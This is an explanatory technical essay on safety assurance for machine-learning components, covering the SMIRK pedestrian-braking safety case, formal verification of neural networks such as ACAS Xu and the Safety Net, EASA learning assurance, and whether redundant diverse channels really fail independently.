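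ISO is now developing a full standard, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of an ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and a safety lifecycle for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these for particular methods such as machine learning. Both parts are at an early stage, so usable requirements are probably years away.

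### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a small problem

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a published safety case, shows how much work such an argument takes. It documents SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that is meant to avoid hitting pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE built SMIRK with several companies. They followed ISO 21448, then still a draft, to find the hazards, and used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, for the network.

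AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the larger system. Each stage ends with an argument, and together they require 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

The team kept the operating domain very small. SMIRK drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope.

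When radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK uses a neural network to look for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone. If the network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage doesn't reject it, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

The team generated the data by running eight simulated people through 616 scenarios each, plus 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cubes and cones. They trained the network on only three of the people, all adults in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not helped develop the network then tested it on three others: a woman in business clothes, a construction worker and a child. This is a good way to split the data, because using images of the same person in both training and testing would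 have made the test too easy.

The final test used 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

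The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss. The results section allows 3%, and the complete system meets only this looser limit.

The team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian, which slightly distorts the first two rows in opposite directions. If only images with a pedestrian are counted, SMIRK identified 98% within 80 metres and missed 3.4% within 50 metres.

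The safety cage raised the number of misses at close range from 165 images to 2,927. More than 90% of the added misses were of the construction worker, whose clothes probably looked unlike anything in the training data. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, so a road worker could go undetected for the rest of the car's approach. SMIRK also missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.

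In simulations of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead and the car couldn't stop in time, although the network had made no mistake. The 25 scenarios were selected systematically from 2,430 combinations. Even if they had been a random sample of real demands, they would show only that the miss probability is below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

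The limits also need a better justification. The team adapted them from earlier research and checked them in the simulator, whereas Pai derived the requirement for airport signs from the severity of the hazard. Whether a limit of 7% per image is safe depends on how often the misses coincide.

The largest gap is area 3. The simulator contains only what somebody scripts, so the tests can't reveal an object or a kind of weather that the team didn't think of. The team warns that its non-pedestrian examples have very little variety. All the simulated people share one radar signature. RISE's *SMIRK*, the project's code page, adds that the team assumed compliance with ISO 26262 rather than demonstrating it, and that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

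The successor project, RISE's *SMILE IV*, applies the safety architecture to two uses of small autonomous vehicles in different environments. Its partners include Volvo Group, and Halmstad University lists its end date as November 2026. Real vehicles could begin to close the gap left by the simulator, although SMIRK's figures do not apply to them.

### Whether a miss is a systematic failure

ISO 21448 does not treat a miss as a fault, but IEC 61508 arguably covers it already. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 reproduces a definition of systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, procedures or similar factors can eliminate. A fixed network's miss fits this definition well, since it recurs with the same picture until the owner retrains the network or changes the installation.

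Werling and colleagues, who include a specialist from the certification company exida, point out that engineers outside the car industry already treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety. They also find the car industry's term misleading, because nobody intends a system to misdetect a pedestrian.

The argument for a separate category is that performance limitations need different measures from faults. Code reviews and programming rules prevent many software faults, but they don't improve a model's performance in fog. ISO 21448 justifies its separate framework on these grounds. TR 5469 is compatible with both views, because it extends the IEC 61508 measures against systematic failures to AI but refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations.

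The choice greatly changes what a SIL claim means. In the example loop, the valve, logic solver and camera hardware together have a PFD of 0.005. Suppose the network misses one leak in 20, ten times its allowance.

| Treatment of misses | What the SIL claim counts | Result for this loop |
|---|---|---|
| As systematic failures, controlled through development rules | Hardware PFD of 0.005, plus an assessment of how developers built the network | SIL 2 is possible on paper |
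| As a separate category with its own acceptance test | Hardware PFD of 0.005 | SIL 2 for faults, while the misses pass or fail separately |
| As part of one PFD budget | Hardware and misses, 0.055 in total | SIL 1 |

Under the first treatment, a strict assessor might refuse any certificate because the developer knows of failures and hasn't removed them, while a lenient one might accept good development practice without ever asking for the miss rate. In either case, the owner doesn't learn how often the valve will close.

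Under the second treatment, somebody at least has to measure the misses. But if the team responsible for them chooses its own criterion, such as "no worse than a human inspector", the loop can pass both tests and still provide far less protection than the risk analysis assumed. Werling and colleagues similarly warn of duplicated work and gaps in responsibility between the two car standards.

They accept that the separation works for driver assistance, because the driver is the fallback. For a lane-keeping system, engineers can prevent extreme steering with a simple limiter that meets ISO 26262. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and test drives can demonstrate that rate. Once the driver may look away, as in the BMW traffic-jam system behind their framework, the perception system must be free of dangerous faults and also very good at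 its task. Their framework therefore assigns probabilities to both faults and misses and combines them into one risk estimate.

A leak detector that closes a valve without anyone's approval is closer to the second case. The single budget suits it best, because its PFD should cover failures to act from any cause. IEC 61508 doesn't require such a budget, so the owner should write it into the safety requirements. Engineers can still use ISO 21448 to find triggering conditions, as long as its acceptance criterion comes from the same budget.

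### Whether unknown scenarios have a probability

The budget can include area 3 even though nobody can estimate the probability of an individual scenario that nobody has thought of. The acceptance criterion only requires a limit on the combined probability of all such scenarios, and sampling can provide one.

Engineers can investigate real leaks and check whether each involved a condition missing from their list. If they find no new conditions in about 3,700 independent leaks, they can claim with 95% confidence that unlisted conditions make up less than 0.0008 of leaks. Even if the network missed every one of those, the total would stay within 0.005. If a few new conditions do turn up, engineers can estimate the chance that the next leak involves another new one with a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number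 of leaks. With three such conditions in 600 leaks, the chance is about 0.5%.

The objection is much stronger in practice. The sample has to come from real operation, because a team that stages leaks can stage only the conditions it has thought of. At one leak per plant every ten years, 3,700 leaks would take 37,000 plant-years. Carmakers can collect this evidence far more easily than gas plants can, because a large fleet of cars meets new situations every day. Searching a simulator for failures may find new hazardous scenarios, but it can't replace operating data because it doesn't show how often those scenarios occur.

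A leak camera can still collect part of the evidence without any leaks. Steam, fog, glare and wet concrete appear in ordinary video, and engineers can count how often a new kind of background appears. Ten cameras would record about 3,700 days of video in a year, but the effective sample is smaller because neighbouring days and plants share weather. Engineers can then add simulated plumes to each new background and test the network on the resulting video.

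Quiet video provides no information about new kinds of leak, such as a gas introduced by a change of feedstock. For those, the owner has to rely on the operating domain set out in the safety case. The safety case lists the gases the camera can detect, claims no protection against any others, and requires a new assessment before the plant starts to process an unlisted gas.

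## What can be proved about a network

Formal verification can establish what a network does for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs. The user supplies the network, the set of inputs and a property the outputs should have. A solver then searches the set for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

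A proof doesn't require a sample of 598 leaks and has no confidence level. But somebody has to define the inputs and the property exactly, which is possible for only some safety functions.

### How a solver covers every input

Many networks consist of simple units called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such units:

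a = max(0, 2x − 1), b = max(0, 1 − 2x), y = a + b

The property to prove is that the output y never exceeds 1. The solver first computes a range for each unit and finds that a and b both lie between 0 and 1. This shows only that y is at most 2, so the solver splits the inputs at x = 0.5. At or above 0.5, b is zero and y equals 2x − 1, which is at most 1. Below 0.5, a is zero and y equals 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the solver would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

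Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Solvers are practical only because they usually don't have to check most of these cases separately.

### Collision avoidance and Reluplex

Much early verification work used ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft mathematically and calculate a table of scores for each possible advisory in each situation. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the table's raw data at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer they cite has 512 MB.

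A neural network can approximate the table in much less space. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000. But an approximation may be wrong in a few situations, and a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the other one. Engineers therefore wanted to prove, for example, that the network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

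*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

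The 45 test networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, were an early version of ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished. The same networks are now easy to check, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

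### What current verifiers can handle

The competition compared 13 tools on networks of very different sizes. "Settled" in the table means the tool either proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Most checks settled by an established tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
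| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The checks on VGG16 concern small changes to particular pictures, sometimes to a single pixel. Most units stay on the same side of zero under such small changes, so the solver has few separate cases to check. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

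The solvers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Most of these errors came from one unfinished tool, but the winner, α,β-CROWN, also had one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. Nobody knows whether the extra 77 proofs are correct, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other networks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote the code from prompts.

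An assessor should therefore ask for agreement between two independent solvers, or for a proof checkable by a much simpler program. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require such proofs, but only as a longer-term goal.

### The Safety Net

The ten properties of ACAS Xu cover only part of what the system should do. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set the much stricter requirement that the system give the same advisory as the original table at every point in the table. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

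Their design, a Safety Net, combines a network with a list of its mistakes:

1. Train the network on every point in the table.
2. Run the finished network on every point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, with the correct advisory, in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and consult the lookup table first. Use the network only if the point isn't there.

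The network was tested on its own training data, which makes sense here because it only has to memorise a finite table and will never receive an input outside it. This would normally be a serious error, because a network usually has to generalise from its training examples.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
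| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | About 860-fold | About 18-fold |

Both systems would fit on current hardware. On a workstation, they take less than 0.1 milliseconds to produce an advisory, and ACAS X needs only one a second. A worse network would make the lookup table larger but would not make the advice less accurate. In the vertical system, the network's 2.23% error rate means storing about 800,000 points, which take up nearly all the memory the system uses.

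Comparison with the 4 GiB table overstates the savings, because that table belongs to ACAS X itself and the grids that Christensen and colleagues compressed are much smaller. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points in total and VCAS about 36 million. A plain list with one byte per point for the advisory would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, smaller than its plain list, but the HCAS networks alone are larger than the HCAS list.

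The method could still be useful at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the problem, far too many to store as a plain list on today's flight computers. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of points, each part would have about four million exceptions. Nobody has yet shown what error rate a network would achieve at that scale, and Christensen and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for certified ACAS X.

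### Between the grid points

Aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. A network can agree with the table at two neighbouring points and give a different advisory between them. The Safety Net avoids this by rounding to a grid point before running the network, but the rounding introduces its own error.

HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced around the circle, they are 9° apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5°. At a range of 50,000 feet, a 4.5° shift places the other aircraft almost 4,000 feet to one side of its real position. The advisory is certain to match the table's answer for the rounded position, but it may not be the best one for the real position. The original systems reduce this problem by interpolating between the scores of neighbouring points.

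*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier design that proved agreement over continuous regions. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the designers divided the space between grid values into boxes. For each box, solvers including Reluplex checked whether every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the solvers couldn't confirm this, the box went into the lookup table.

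This guarantee is stronger, but it covered only a small part of the problem. The designers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters with zero seconds left to the closest approach, which still produced 304,000 boxes. Checking single points takes much less computation because it only requires running the network. Neither method can detect a mistake in the collision table, since both treat the table as correct.

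### When nobody can write the specification

Collision avoidance suits these methods because the correct answer for every grid point existed before anyone trained a network. No such answers exist for a leak camera, because its possible images are too numerous to list and no rule determines which ones show gas. At 320 by 240 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are 256⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ possible infrared images, a number with about 185,000 digits.

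To prove that the network detects every leak, a solver would need a mathematical definition of the set of all images that show a leak. Anyone who had that definition would already have solved most of the detection problem. "A person" is just as hard to define, as the wheelchair example in TR 5469 illustrates.

One way around this is to use a second network to define the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, this network generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A solver checks whether the network that estimates the distance stays close to the correct value over small ranges of those inputs. The best solvers settled 20 of 21 such checks, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. Another benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

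A gas plant could build a similar generator for plumes. The proof would then cover every image the generator can produce, an infinite set that no test could cover. If real plumes in fog look different from those images, the proof does not apply to them. Tests on simulated leaks have the same limitation.

Engineers can also give the network a simpler task. Suppose a network in the logic solver combines readings from four conventional gas detectors. The input set is then just every combination of four readings from zero to full scale, and the owner can state useful properties precisely:

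- If any two detectors read above 40% of the lower flammability limit, the network commands a shutdown.
- If one reading rises and the others stay the same, the network never cancels a shutdown.

Current solvers should easily handle a network this small. The benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts includes properties of both types, although it checks the second type only around particular inputs, and seven tools settled all of its checks. The proof would rule out a class of errors in the logic, but it would not show whether the gas reaches two detectors. That depends on where engineers put the detectors, which they already have to consider for conventional logic.

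### Small changes to a single picture

For image networks, researchers most often prove local robustness. They start with a correctly labeled picture and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. A solver then proves that no combination of these changes alters the network's answer, or finds one that does.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be robust. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The permitted change is measured in brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

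| Picture set and permitted change | Correct on the original picture | Correct and proved robust | Solver ran out of time (1,000 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of two levels is hardly visible, yet about a fifth of the first network's correct answers had no proof. The network trained to tolerate eight levels was also much less accurate on unchanged pictures. A leak detector can lose little accuracy if it has to recognise 99.5% of leaks.

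Robustness to physical changes is even harder to prove. One benchmark covers a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. The movements it allows include shifts of 0.01 mm and turns of 0.00025°, which are smaller than the movements of a camera on a mast in a light wind.

Suppose that a team nevertheless proves that its leak detector still reports gas in all 598 test clips after any change of up to two levels. This would be good evidence that ordinary sensor noise won't cause a miss in those scenes. The proofs would still cover only those 598 leaks, and they wouldn't cover fog, which changes an image by far more than two levels. The network could also miss a plume that isn't in the sample, and continue to miss it after any small change to the image. The team would still need the statistical argument to estimate the miss rate, with the proofs as supporting evidence.

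### From the verified model to the installed one

Solvers usually treat a network as a mathematical function computed with exact numbers. The installed program rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding gives 1. A compiler or graphics processor may well change the order to save time.

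Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used this effect in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) to defeat every verifier they tested. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in the installed environment. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic is therefore unreliable for the installed network. These networks were designed maliciously, so the installed version of an ordinary network would probably differ only in borderline cases. But the result matters to an owner who buys a network and relies on the supplier's proof.

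Developers often quantise a network to fit it on a small device, replacing its parameters with coarser numbers such as 8-bit integers. The quantised network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically carry over. Developers can verify the quantised version directly, or prove the property of the original with enough margin to cover the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs.

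With the Safety Net, developers can repeat the check of every grid point on the compiled program and the flight hardware. At the workstation speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured, running all 39 million points would take about half an hour. A flight computer would be slower, but even at a hundredth of that speed the check would take only about two days. Developers of a leak camera cannot check every possible input, so they have to rerun a sample of test clips on the installed device and compare the results.

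### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the evidence it expects about a trained model. Developers have to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, performs well on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote EASA's definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

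The guidance turns this into objectives. Developers must set quality requirements for their data and check the data against them, measure performance on independent datasets, and document how they produced each version of the model. They also have to show that converting the trained model for the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour. Under another objective, LM-04, they must provide a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data they used.

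LM-04 is hard to satisfy for a large network. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA accepts that theoretical limits are usually too loose to be useful. They argue that a Safety Net meets the objective exactly because its error over the whole grid is zero. This argument is convincing for the grid if developers justify the rounding separately. A leak detector has no complete list of inputs, so its developer would have to rely mainly on tests with representative leaks.

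Even a complete proof might not be enough for approval at first. Aviation grades components from level A, where an error could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C to E, and only if training ends before the model enters service. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, so ACAS X may well be excluded.

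EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) did not list the second proposal among its recent work.

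In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance that would extend coverage to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

The industry standard that should supply the detailed methods is late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

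Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that flies.

The FAA has worked from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a bad recommendation has a much smaller effect than a shutdown valve that fails to close.

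## Adding a second, different channel

When engineers can't make one channel dependable enough, they often add a second that works differently. At the gas plant, the owner could install a conventional point detector, which samples the air at a fixed spot, and let either device close the valve. Suppose the camera network misses one leak in 200 and the point detector misses one in 100. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss one leak in 20,000. Testing that figure directly would take almost 60,000 leaks without a joint miss, while testing each channel separately would take about 900 in total. But separate tests are enough only if the misses are unrelated, and they rarely are.

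### Three ways to vote

Engineers describe a voting arrangement by how many of its channels must call for a shutdown. In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) system, either channel can close the valve. A 2oo2 system needs both, and a 2oo3 system needs any two of three. The table below assumes that each channel misses 1% of leaks and mistakes 2% of passing steam clouds for gas, and that all errors are independent.

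| Arrangement | Leaks missed | Steam clouds that cause a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 2% |
| 1oo2 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 2oo2 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 2oo3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The 1oo2 arrangement nearly eliminates misses but doubles spurious trips, and 2oo2 does the reverse. A third channel improves both figures but has to be bought and maintained. If the channels' errors coincided completely, every row would match the first.

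Two channels can also disagree, so designers have to decide in advance how the system will respond. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2oo2 arrangement of two different neural networks that outputs "undecided" when they disagree. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe how Swedish State Railways ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. If a 2oo2 leak detector closes the valve on "undecided", it has the misses and spurious trips of a 1oo2 system.

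No voting rule can detect a leak that every channel missed. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, use this fact to put limits on what voting can achieve. Suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. The best rule gets two of the three objects right and the worst gets one. The gap between those limits shows how much the choice of rule matters, and developers can measure it before they choose one.

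### Why the probabilities do not multiply

Some leaks are hard for almost any instrument to detect. If the network misses a leak, it was probably a hard one, so the point detector is more likely than usual to miss it too.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee turned this idea into a model of separately written programs. They gave each demand x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program developed in a certain way fails on it. Two programs developed separately in that way both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives:

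P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the failure probability of a typical single program. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It can't be negative, so on average two such programs do no better than two that fail independently. They do equally well only if all demands are equally difficult.

Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two channels to have different difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, because developers may use different methods for each. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, restate the result:

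P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels, zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

For the gas plant, suppose that 5% of leaks are hard and that the two devices' misses are independent within each group.

| Leaks | Share | Network misses | Point detector misses | Both miss |
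|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| Hard | 5% | 8.1% | 16.2% | 1.3% |
| All | 100% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.066% |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The real joint figure is:

0.95 × 0.001 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.081 × 0.162 ≈ 0.00066

The joint miss probability is about 13 times the product of the two channels' separate miss probabilities. Covariance accounts for 0.00061 of the joint probability, and nearly all the joint misses are hard leaks. The second channel is still well worth having, because it cuts misses from one in 200 to about one in 1,500.

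The result improves if the two devices have trouble with different leaks. Suppose that the network has trouble with the 5% of leaks that occur in fog, and the point detector with a different 5%, where the wind carries the gas away from it. With the same miss rates as before, about 0.000018 of leaks now get past both devices, fewer than if their misses were independent. The owner can make this more likely by choosing a second detector that works well in the conditions where the camera is known to be weak. A strong wind may still make the same leaks hard for both devices, though, because it also thins the plume in the camera's picture.

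Given these figures, hard leaks would test the pair better than ordinary ones. In 300 staged hard leaks, the owner should expect both channels to miss about four. Staging 300 ordinary leaks would probably produce no joint misses, so the owner would learn almost nothing about how far the channels' weaknesses overlap.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared each version's 241 outputs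 per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 cases, ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

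The students had not copied from one another, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

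The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most were written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that some critics had misdescribed their work, which examined only whether failures are statistically independent. They had not originally rejected the use of several versions, but had warned that such a system may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independence.

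A recent repetition supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs, in all three languages, made the same geometrical mistake. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, across all possible groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one of the three programs, but not one that two of them share.

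Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, draw on this experiment and on a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They conclude that a diverse pair of programs fails, on average, one or two orders of magnitude less often than a single program. This average is useful for deciding whether to build a second channel, but it is much weaker evidence about a particular pair, which may be far from average.

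### Two learned channels

A second neural network is often the cheapest second channel because it can use the same camera and recordings. But it is also the channel most likely to miss the same hazards as the first.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the contents of small photographs, and varied what the two networks had in common. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks are always wrong together. In the gas example above, the correlation is about 0.09, yet joint misses are 13 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

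Changing the architecture or how the starting parameters were set made practically no difference to the correlation. With the same training data, it stayed at about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training the networks on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65.

That sounds like progress, but the networks with separate data were also less accurate. The correlation and the average accuracy together determine how often both networks are wrong:

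| Task | What the two networks share | Error correlation | One network wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Data, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 8.8% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | None of these | 0.58 | 10.4% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Data, architecture and starting method | 0.73 | 27.7% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Photographs | None of these | 0.65 | 33.7% | 11.4% | 26% |

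The more diverse pair was no better on letters and clearly worse on photographs. A lower correlation is therefore not a goal in itself. A developer with few leak recordings could easily make the system worse by splitting them between two networks.

Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the images by how confident the networks were. The correlation was at least 0.99 in the eighth of images where the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the eighth where they were least confident. The opposite pattern would be better for a leak detector, because when both networks confidently report "no gas", their agreement adds very little.

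Training two networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but also made the networks worse. Giving them different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better than the other measures, though the remaining correlation was still far too high to treat the errors as independent. These were toy problems with simple networks, so the exact figures are of little use for predicting how a real leak detector would behave. The ranking still seems plausible, with different inputs helping most, separate training data next, and a different architecture hardly at all.

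Real sensors give similar results. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a detector that used only lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They recorded which of 187,544 objects in street scenes each detector found. Their counts can be used to compare how often both detectors missed the same object with the product of their separate miss rates.

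| Objects | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| More than 50 metres away | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The miss rates are high because the count includes distant and half-hidden objects, and a detection had to match the object's position fairly closely. The correlation over all objects is about 0.4, lower than for any pair of networks in the previous table, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Distance explains some of the overlap, since distant objects are hard for both sensors. But it can't explain all of it, because within 10 metres the joint misses are still almost twice the product.

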